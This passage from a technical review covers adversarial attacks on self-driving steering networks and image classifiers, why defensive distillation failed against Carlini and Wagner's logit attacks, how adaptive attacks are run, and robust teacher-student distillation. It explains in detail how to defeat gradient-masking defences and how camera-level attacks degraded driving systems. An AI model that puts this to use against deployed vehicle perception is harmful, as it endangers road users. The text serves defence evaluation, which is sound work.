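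With λ at 0.1, distillation cut IT-FGSM's success rate on Epoch from about 60% to near 10%, a much larger drop than retraining achieved. It also reduced Opt's success rate, but did not protect the networks against Opt_uni or either version of AdvGAN.

Even these gains call for caution, because the formula does not reward robustness. If the new network has the same architecture as the old one, an exact copy of the old weights brings the loss to zero, and that copy is as easy to attack as the original. Any gain has to come from the ways the new network differs from the old one, and there is no reason in the formula to expect those differences to help against a stronger attack.

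### Why the stronger attacks got through

Deng and colleagues suggest that distillation weakens IT-FGSM and Opt by smoothing the network's gradients, and that AdvGAN still works because it learns which features of the road matter, such as lane markings. But AdvGAN's generator also learns by following the steering network's gradients, and Opt_uni uses the same optimiser as Opt. If smoothing had made those gradients useless, both attacks should have failed too, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole result.

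Unequal perturbation budgets offer a simpler explanation. AdvGAN could change a pixel by 0.3, which is 30 times IT-FGSM's ε. Even if 0.01 was the size of each of IT-FGSM's five steps and the total could reach 0.05, AdvGAN's limit was six times as large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack with ε = 0.01 moves the angle by 0.4, and that distillation makes the network five times less sensitive. The same attack now moves the angle by only 0.08 and fails. An attacker who raises ε to 0.04 moves it by 0.32 and succeeds again, with less than a seventh of AdvGAN's limit. Distillation would have smoothed the network, but only enough that attacks needed larger perturbations.

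Opt has no fixed budget, but its design could make a defence look stronger than it is. It optimises for a steering deviation of 0.3 while keeping the change to the image small. Only deviations above 0.3 count as successes, so the attack has almost no margin. If the network becomes less sensitive, the search may end at a deviation of 0.28. The success rate would then drop sharply, even though the car would steer almost as badly as before.

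Deng and colleagues varied the success threshold but did not report a plot of each attack's success rate against its budget for the original and defended networks. Such a plot would show how much protection the defences provided.

The attacks also differ in how much they search, which made a large difference when *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on driving networks under the same limit on pixel changes. Its own attack builds one faint change for a whole video clip that disturbs both steering and speed. It makes up to 250 passes over the clip and gives more weight to whichever has been disturbed less. On simulated clips, no pixel could change by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.008 on Deng and colleagues' scale. Against a network called CILRS, the attack moved the steering angle by an average of 29.2 degrees and the speed by 22 km/h, while single-step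 FGSM moved the angle by 1.0 degree. IT-FGSM's five steps may therefore have been too few to find the worst change within its budget, and its low success rates after retraining or distillation could partly reflect a weak search.

UniAda's success rate also depends heavily on the threshold. The attack moved CILRS's steering angle by more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of frames and by more than 28 degrees on 45.4%. For MotionTransformer, a network that also uses the motion between frames, the figures were 33.5% and 5.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the attack universal, but they built each perturbation for a particular clip of 15 to 66 frames and tested it on the same clip. None of the three networks they attacked had any defence.

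It is harder to say whether proper adversarial training, with examples recomputed at every step, would have stopped the stronger attacks. It probably would have helped against faint changes, as it does for image classifiers. But AdvGAN's limit of 0.3 is about ten times the limit that Mądry and colleagues used for colour photographs, and Deng and colleagues noticed that its changes resembled the yellow and white lane lines. If an attack can add a convincing lane marking in the wrong place, the altered frame may really look like a road that bends the other way. Training the network to ignore that marking could also teach it to ignore real ones.

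### Whether secrecy protects a car

Deng and colleagues found that the attacks worked far less well on networks they had not been built for. They used the two universal attacks and AdvGAN to make adversarial examples on each of the three networks, then tested them on the other two. They left out IT-FGSM and Opt, which need access to the target network for every frame. The success rate averaged about 4%, with a median of about 2%. Based on these results, they advised carmakers to keep the details of their networks confidential.

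Opt_uni examples made on VGG16 were one serious exception to the average, succeeding on 30.0% of frames against DAVE-2. At 20 frames a second, that would mean six badly wrong steering angles every second if the failures were spread evenly.

Zhang and colleagues also found weak transfer between CILRS and CILR, although CILRS is just CILR with an extra output for speed, so Deng and colleagues' result is not limited to their three networks. They suggested that regressors trained on the same task may fit quite different functions, whereas classifiers tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but they did not test this.

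But weak transfer between a few networks does not show that secrecy would stop a determined attacker. Neither group designed its attacks to transfer. An attacker who can send images to a network and read its outputs can train a substitute to imitate it, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early attack of this kind that worked against commercial online services. Deng and colleagues used their other driving networks as substitutes rather than training one to imitate the target. Their threat model is also hard to reconcile with their advice, because an attacker with malware between the camera and the network may be able to copy the network as well.

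Two papers give further reasons for doubt. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle drives ahead of the victim and displays patches that steer it towards a destination of the attacker's choice. The attack had high success rates against two driving systems, which the paper presents as evidence of strong transfer. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who could neither see inside the driving system nor send it queries. They ran closed-loop tests on two systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator and attacked only the cameras. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and the third added faint ghost objects.

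The driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by up to 99%. Attacking only some of the frames still caused severe failures. The blur and the stripes do not depend on the network's weights, so keeping the weights secret would not prevent them. Sahu and colleagues tested the systems without any robust training and proposed a separate detector as the defence.

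### Training against bad images instead of attackers

Much of the later work on making steering networks robust deals with poor images, such as those from fog or a faulty camera. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, used nine basic corruptions: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in six colour and brightness channels. They prepared several strengths of each in advance. In every round, they found the strength of each corruption that most worsened the current network's performance, then trained on those nine sets of images plus the clean ones. They finished with a brief round of training on clean images alone.

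This approach has the same min-max structure as adversarial training, and it updates the worst case as the network changes. But the "attacker" can only choose from a short list of corruptions and must apply the same one to every image in a set. It cannot tailor changes to individual pixels, as the more effective gradient-based attacks do.

The method works well as a defence against bad images. Shen and colleagues measured mean accuracy, the share of frames with an error within a set limit, averaged over six limits from strict to lenient. On one dataset, the method raised mean accuracy by 2 points on clean images, 22 points on combined corruptions and 14 points on corruption types absent from training, such as snow and fog. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points on their larger set of Honda driving images and rose by 20 points on a Waymo dataset. None of their four test conditions included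 a gradient-based attack.

*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) trained the network to reconstruct the clean image from the corrupted one as well as predict the steering angle, and removed the reconstruction part afterwards. It drew the strength of each corruption at random from a range that widened during training. On images from Audi's dataset, with the Nvidia architecture, mean accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.7% on clean frames and from 43.1% to 79.1% on combined corruptions. In the same comparison, Shen and colleagues' method reached 80.5% on clean frames and 67.4% on combined corruptions.

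Villarreal and colleagues tested their AutoJoin network on FGSM and PGD images. At the largest budget, ε = 0.1, it kept a mean accuracy of about 81% under both attacks, while a network trained only on clean images fell to about 50%. They made the attack images on a network trained only on clean data, so what they describe as a superb ability to resist gradient-based attacks is resistance to transferred attacks, which are often weak against steering networks anyway. The PGD images may also not have been very strong. They left the ordinary network with 51.1% accuracy, slightly more than the 50.1% under FGSM, although PGD's several steps, if well chosen, should do at least as much damage as FGSM's single step. A white-box attack on the AutoJoin network itself could give a very different result.

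In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Camara (2022) trained a steering network with FGSM images and ran it on a small physical car at 20 frames a second. He reports better driving, but he set out to test whether the network could cope with lighting it had not seen in training.

Better performance on corrupted images is no substitute for testing against an attacker. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four driving planners, one of which had an image encoder hardened by data augmentation. That planner resisted an adversarial patch best on one recorded drive, but it was still highly vulnerable when the attacker could alter the digital image directly.

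## Defensive distillation and the attacks that broke it

The steering experiment did not show how much of distillation's gain came from gradient masking. Researchers have largely settled that question for image classifiers, which defensive distillation was designed for. The method appeared in late 2015 with near-perfect results against one attack. Within a year, two researchers had shown that the adversarial examples still existed and that the attack had failed only because distillation removed the gradient it needed to find them.

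### Training at a high temperature

The inputs to a classifier's softmax, one number for each class, are known as logits. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where z is the vector of logits. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together. If a classifier has only two classes and its logits are 10 for "stop sign" and 0 for "yield sign", the probability of "stop sign" is 99.995% at T = 1 and 52.5% at T = 100.

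Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the temperature in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and record the probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
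4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

A soft label holds more information than a hard one. For example, an untidy 7 might be labelled 60% "7" and 40% "1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to make the second network less overconfident and its output smoother around each training image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities. But the finished network runs at temperature T = 1. They had only an intuition that the weights would preserve the low sensitivity, and they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

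They tested the method with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It tried to turn each of 100 images into each of the nine other classes, and could alter at most 112 input values. Its success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
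| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 points at every temperature tested, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes rose slightly. This was a far better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adversarial training offers.

Distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, yet the attack needed to alter only about seven to nine times as many input values as before. We would expect a much larger increase if the network had really become that much less sensitive.

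### Why the gradients vanished

The second network must match its soft labels after the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns logits roughly 100 times larger. If an ordinary network's logit for "stop sign" is 10 higher than its logit for "yield sign", the gap in the distilled network is about 1,000. The division reduces that gap to 10 during training, but at T = 1 the softmax receives the full 1,000.

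With a gap of 10, the probability of "yield sign" is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has the same size, which is small but usable. With a gap of 1,000, the probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. These networks' 32-bit numbers cannot represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The probability of "stop sign" is then exactly 1 and the gradient is exactly 0. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

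Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the growth in the logits on handwritten digits. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

Defensive distillation shrinks the gradients an attacker would follow, but it doesn't make the image harder to misclassify. The network picks the class with the largest logit, and dividing every logit by 100 doesn't change which class that is. The distilled network therefore has the same adversarial examples at T = 1 as at T = 100, where the gradients are large enough to use. An attacker can recover those gradients by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax.

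### Attacking the logits

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation by modifying the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax and made two other minor changes. On digits, with T = 100, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against the distilled network and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, but they cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

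Their second attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, does without the softmax altogether. To make the network output a chosen wrong class t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z stands for the logits. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the logit of class t is below the largest of the others, and c balances the two terms. With κ at 0, the second term stops falling as soon as the logit of class t equals the largest of the others. In the stop-sign example, the second term starts at 1,000, and its gradient is about 100 times larger than in an ordinary network.

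This attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on distilled and ordinary networks alike, and in versions for three different norms. Since the success rates are all 100%, the useful comparison is how large a change the attack needed. These are the averages for a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 |
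|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That seems right for the digits, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the size of the change the attack needed, a larger effect than their summary suggests. The change needed was still only 0.023, within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. They also trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of change needed. When they reran the older attack over the same range of temperatures, its success rate fell sharply, as Papernot and colleagues had reported.

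Carlini and Wagner also tested whether adversarial examples made on an ordinary digit network would fool a distilled one, which required no gradients from the distilled network. Raising κ, the attack's confidence parameter, makes the attack continue until the ordinary network scores the target class t well above the others, so that it misclassifies the example with high confidence. At κ = 40, nearly all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed only κ = 20, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

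These attacks may have been more elaborate than necessary. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple gradient-sign attack also gets past defensive distillation if it aims for a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner had found that a single gradient-sign step still failed when they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

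Gradient masking is therefore weak protection. It stops an attacker who follows the gradient of the standard loss, but not one who changes the loss, transfers examples from another network or searches without gradients. A steering regressor has no softmax to saturate, so saturation cannot explain Deng and colleagues' results, but gradients can disappear in other ways.

### Twenty-two more defences

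Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for gradient masking in nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on broken gradients. Some of these included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran the image through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

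One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a string of zeros and ones, which gradients cannot pass through. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation of the encoding when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone.

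By 2020 most researchers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks were poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from three leading conferences. Nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. Under better attacks, all 13 fell short of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than the network they were meant to protect. This shows that a paper's own adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness, but it doesn't give a failure rate for all defences, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas.

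Adversarial training held up much better. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and its accuracy on the 2026 leaderboard was still within two points of the original figure. This is probably mainly because its training loop already contains a strong gradient-based attack. When training uses single-step FGSM, a network can sometimes lower its loss just by masking its gradients. Masking is harder against an attack that takes many small steps from random starts, so the network has to become less sensitive to changes in the input. The original claims were also modest, which left less for a stronger attack to disprove.

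Adversarial training depends on using a strong attack during training. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that performed worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone. One of them, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of about 50% under attack, but this fell to 32% in their tests. Adversarial training of the same architecture without the deletions gives more than 40%. The attack used to train ME-Net did not account for the random deletions, so the training data rarely included the network's real worst cases.

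### How to run an adaptive test

An adaptive test begins only after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence, and they need a new test if they later change it. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on the whole system, including any filter in front of the network, and adding complexity only where that fails. If the defence is randomised, the attacker should average the gradient over many random draws at each step.

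The attacker's choice of loss matters most. Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence that had a separate detector for each class. Its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once, but an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the class that the network outputs. Targeting that detector alone cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

The attack should then run until more steps and more random starts make little difference. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them, which gives a lower and more realistic figure than the average for each attack.

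They list five signs that a test is too weak or that the defence is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. Villarreal and colleagues' steering test had a mild case of this.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Thermometer encoding had this sign from the start, since transferred examples reduced accuracy to 67% when the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
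- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images. It could replace the whole image, so it ought to succeed every time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In a sound evaluation, accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. One robust student network that Takahashi and colleagues tested was 60.1% accurate under FGSM, 54.5% under PGD, 53.3% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 51.8% under AutoAttack.

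A defence that shows none of the five signs may still fail, and an automated tool cannot replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They also point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Most driving papers test with standard attacks, so their figures for robust accuracy are best read as upper limits.

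### Defensive distillation in recent driving research

Since 2025, driving researchers have mentioned defensive distillation more often than they have tested it alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* compared several kinds of defence on openpilot and YOLO, but not defensive distillation. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) say it struggles to generalise across perturbations, but they did not include it among the six simple defences they tested on traffic signs with adversarial shadows. The closest of the six was label smoothing, which also trains on softened labels. It lowered accuracy on the shadowed signs by 3.7 points for one classifier and 11.7 for another.

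Engineers have also combined defensive distillation with input filters and anomaly detectors for traffic sign recognition. A lower attack success rate for the combination does not show how much distillation contributed.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* accepts that defensive distillation is weak under adaptive attacks, but suggests that it could still be useful against black-box noise and universal perturbations. The evidence for this is not encouraging. Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence examples transferred to a distilled network, and distillation had little effect on either of Deng and colleagues' universal attacks, although those attacks had large budgets. Takahashi and colleagues cite recent work in which adversarial training produces the robustness and distillation only transfers it.

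## Distilling robustness from a large network into a small one

Transferring robustness would be useful in cars because the networks that best resist attacks are too large to run there. WideResNet-34-10, a common choice for robust image classification, has about 46 million weights and needs 13.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, according to *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019). MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices, has 2.3 million weights and needs 187 million operations. Some steering networks are also small. Nvidia's original DAVE-2 had about 250,000 weights, and the version that Deng and colleagues attacked had 6.3 million.

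Small networks also gain least from adversarial training. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for one variant of adversarial training on networks of three sizes. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.3% for WideResNet-34-10, 50.0% for the smaller ResNet-18 and 47.1% for MobileNetV2, the smallest. Clean accuracy also fell, from 84.8% for the largest network to 80.1% for the smallest.

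Adversarial distillation is meant to narrow this gap by training the small network to copy a large robust one. Engineers could instead shrink the large network by deleting weights, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that this leaves it just as deep, so it may not run any faster.

### Imitating a robust teacher under attack

Goldblum and colleagues' method, ARD, trains the student by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(r(x)\,\|\,s_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(s_\theta(x), y\big)\right]$$

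r(x) stands for the robust teacher's probabilities on the clean image and s(x + δ) for the student's on the attacked image. The temperature τ softens both. The first term penalises the difference between them, the second is the usual loss on the true label, and α sets their relative weights. In most of the experiments α was 1, which removes the second term. Training finds δ by running ten-step PGD against the current student, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

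Suppose a clean image shows a stop sign, and the teacher gives 70% to "stop", 25% to "yield" and 5% to "speed limit". On the attacked image, the student gives 50%, 40% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the target. With the true label as the target, the gradients are −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training keeps pushing the student towards 100% certainty in "stop". With the teacher's soft label, they are −0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and they reach zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

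Defensive distillation has neither a robust teacher nor attacked images, and its apparent gains came from a saturated softmax. Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for MobileNetV2 show how much each ingredient contributes. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on clean images, ordinary ResNet-18 teacher | 93.53% | 0% |
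| Distillation on clean images, robust WideResNet teacher | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD, ordinary WideResNet teacher | 84.43% | 42.51% |
| ARD, robust WideResNet teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |

Most of the robustness comes from the attacked images, since ARD reached 42.5% robust accuracy even with an ordinary teacher. Making the teacher robust added about eight points. The fairest comparison is with adversarial training alone, which ARD with a robust teacher beat by 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of clean accuracy.

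Distillation on clean images takes about 5 hours instead of 41, but it transfers robustness unreliably. A student reached 38.2% robust accuracy when distilled from a robust ResNet-18 with 44.5%, but only 5.5% when distilled from an adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.8%.

The gain from ARD does not seem to come from gradient masking. A 1,000-step PGD attack lowered the student's accuracy only to 50.0%, compared with 46.5% for the network trained without a teacher.

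### Robust soft labels

ARD still uses the true label to guide the attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) replaces that label with the teacher's soft label, r(x), throughout. Its method, RSLAD, searches for the allowed change to the image that moves the student's output furthest from r(x), then trains the student to match r(x) on both the clean image and the attacked one.

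With RSLAD on ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.9% using soft labels from an ordinary teacher, 47.9% using labels softened by a fixed formula and 51.5% using soft labels from a robust teacher. Softness alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit. Clean accuracy was about two points lower with the robust teacher's labels than with the other two kinds.

Li and colleagues reran the main methods on CIFAR-10 in 2026, with the same WideResNet teacher for every distilled student. In each pair below, clean accuracy comes first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

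| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.28% / 0% | 91.82% / 0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.50% / 48.04% | 79.99% / 45.11% |
| TRADES | 82.78% / 47.63% | 80.98% / 46.51% |
| ARD | 83.29% / 50.01% | 81.80% / 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% / 51.49% | 83.11% / 50.28% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 82.96% / 52.46% | 82.19% / 50.86% |

MobileNetV2 trained with RSLAD beats an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on both measures, although ResNet-18 has about five times as many weights. For a car, distillation can therefore help as much as installing a considerably larger computer to run a larger network.

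Progress since RSLAD has been slow. Li and colleagues' method searches for two altered images at once, one that fools the student and one on which the teacher is at least as confident in the right answer as on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on both. The method improved on RSLAD by 1.0 point for ResNet-18 and 0.6 for MobileNetV2, but the MobileNetV2 student lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy. Every distilled network in the table is still 8 to 13 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network of the same design.

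### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Zi and colleagues found that the most robust teacher available is not always the best choice. They trained a ResNet-18 student with six teachers of increasing size, and the student's robustness rose up to WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, showed that size is not the whole explanation. They used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students with teachers from RobustBench, including Bartoldson and colleagues' top entry, the WideResNet-94-16 below. The accuracies are under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

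| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's drop from its peak | Transferable samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |

The weakest teacher produced the best student, while the most robust teacher produced one that did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.5%. The smallest teacher, WideResNet-28-10, produced the worst student, so excessive teacher size can't explain that result.

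The fourth column shows the drop from the student's best accuracy under 20-step PGD to its accuracy at the end of training. This decline is called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on new ones. The students with large drops had teachers that made near-certain predictions even on images built to fool the student. Lee and Chung tested whether this certainty caused the overfitting by mixing increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of the WideResNet-70-16 teacher. The student overfitted more as the teacher's labels became more certain.

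The last column shows how often an attack on the student also disturbs the teacher. Lee and Chung call an attacked image a transferable adversarial sample if the teacher's output on it is closer to the teacher's output under its own worst attack than to its output on the clean image. The two harmful teachers had few such images.

### Images a small network cannot learn

In 2026 Lee and Chung proposed an explanation for why certain labels do harm. They started from the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 of their robust models of a given architecture got wrong, even at each model's most robust point in training. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2 (18% of the training set), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Bad labels can't be the main reason for the failures, since the largest network, WideResNet-34-10, learned most of the images that the MobileNetV2 models got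 wrong.

Lee and Chung's theory reduces the problem to two robust features. Every training image contains one of them, along with patches of random noise. The student can use the first feature, but its design prevents it from detecting the second, so images with the second feature are unlearnable for it. Both teachers are robust and confident on the learnable images. On the unlearnable ones, one teacher uses the second feature and gives a near-certain answer, while the other can't detect it and assigns each class a 50% probability.

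Early in training, the student learns the first feature, and the gradients from the learnable images fade. On an unlearnable image, the student still gives a probability of about 50%. If the teacher gives 99%, the gradient has a size of 0.49, and the student can reduce it only by memorising the noise in that particular image. If the teacher also gives 50%, the gradient is zero, so the student isn't pushed to memorise the noise.

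Memorised noise also harms the student on new images, because an attacker can add the same pattern to them. Lee and Chung proved that, under their assumptions, the student taught by the uncertain teacher has almost no robust error on new learnable images, while the student taught by the confident teacher gets at least about half of them wrong. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way because its labels are always certain.

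The proof shows that this mechanism is possible, but it covers a two-layer network that Lee and Chung built to miss one feature. Their experiment on real photographs is better evidence. They replaced up to 20% of a learnable CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable images and trained ResNet-18 on the mixture. Overfitting got worse both under adversarial training and when the teacher was confident, but robust accuracy stayed stable when the teacher was uncertain.

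### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The theory suggests a test that doesn't require training a student with every candidate teacher:

1. Train one reference network with ordinary adversarial training and stop at its most robust point.
2. Collect the training images it still gets wrong.
3. Attack those images with PGD and measure the average entropy of each candidate teacher's output.
4. Choose a robust teacher with high entropy.

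Entropy measures how widely the teacher spreads its probabilities. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when the teacher is completely certain, to about 2.30, when every class gets 10%. Across a collection of public robust models, Lee and Chung found that teachers with higher entropy on these images tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher accuracy under AutoAttack tended to have less robust ones.

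They also compared a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 and one with 1.882, using five distillation methods. The students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the first teacher and 50.6% with the second, and their clean accuracy was also slightly higher with the second. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Entropy is only useful for comparing teachers that are already robust, because a network that gave every class a probability of 10% would have the highest entropy but teach the student nothing.

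Stopping the student's training early is a simpler precaution, but it may recover only part of the lost robustness. Accuracy under PGD ended at an average of 42.5% with the low-entropy teacher, after a drop of 7.2 points from the peak, and at 55.0% with the high-entropy teacher, after a drop of 0.5 points. If the drops refer to the same PGD test, the two students' peak accuracies still differed by nearly six points. Engineers can also stop the teacher's training early. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that training the teacher past a certain point made the student less robust.

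Another option is to keep the confident teacher and change how the student learns from it. Lee and Chung's 2025 method, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on a version of the image altered to fool the student, so images on which the teacher stays certain count for little. With the 73.71% teacher, this raised ResNet-18 from 44.4% under RSLAD to 50.3%, and MobileNetV2 from 42.6% to 49.9%. These are large improvements, but ResNet-18 reached 52.7% when Lee and Chung used SAAD with a less robust, more uncertain teacher. An older distillation method reached 52.4% with that same teacher, so picking a suitable teacher seems to be the better first step.

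Distillation doesn't remove the weakness to unfamiliar attacks. Lee and Chung tested students distilled from another confident teacher on six types of attack absent from training, including larger pixel changes and changes not bounded by any norm. SAAD had the best average accuracy, but only 27.2%, compared with 50.4% under AutoAttack.

### Learning from several teachers

Takahashi and colleagues added a clean-image teacher to the robust one and compared their two methods with B-MTARD, an earlier method that keeps adjusting the balance between the two teachers during training. On CIFAR-10, the B-MTARD student reached 89.5% clean accuracy, compared with 84.0% for their Joint Distillation method. Under single-step FGSM the two students were almost level, at 60.3% and 60.9%, so B-MTARD would have looked clearly better if FGSM had been the only attack tested. Under AutoAttack, however, B-MTARD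 scored 45.1%, below both Joint Distillation at 51.9% and plain adversarial training at 47.8%.

The extra teacher helps less when the student is small, as it often must be in a car. With a student of 21 million weights, Joint Distillation raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points over the single-teacher version and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2. With a student of one million weights, it raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.7. Training took about one and a half times as long.

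Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, trained a student on only clean images, using several robust teachers. Each teacher was trained on one of four attacks, and for each image the method gives more weight to the teachers whose outputs best match the student's. They report improved robustness to various attacks, but all four training attacks make small changes across the whole image, so the teachers are less diverse than one might expect from their number. The tests used only handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Goldblum and colleagues found that, with clean images, robustness passed to the student from one teacher but hardly at all from another, which is a reason to doubt that the result would hold on road scenes.

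### Detectors and driving networks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifying small photographs. The closest application to driving so far is object detection. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier adversarial training had lowered detectors' mean average precision by about 20 points on clean images from PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. They added a teacher to prevent this loss. The student learns to produce the same internal features on an attacked image as the teacher does on the clean one, with separate penalties for mismatches on objects and on background.

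The teacher was an ordinary detector, so it had no robustness to pass on, and it was the same size as the student, so the method does not compress the network. The robustness comes from adversarial training, and the teacher helps preserve precision on clean images. On those images, one student scored 2.2 points higher than its teacher and 1.6 points higher than the best earlier adversarial training method, which it also exceeded by 0.5 points under attack. Training used a single-step attack, which is a weak basis for robustness.

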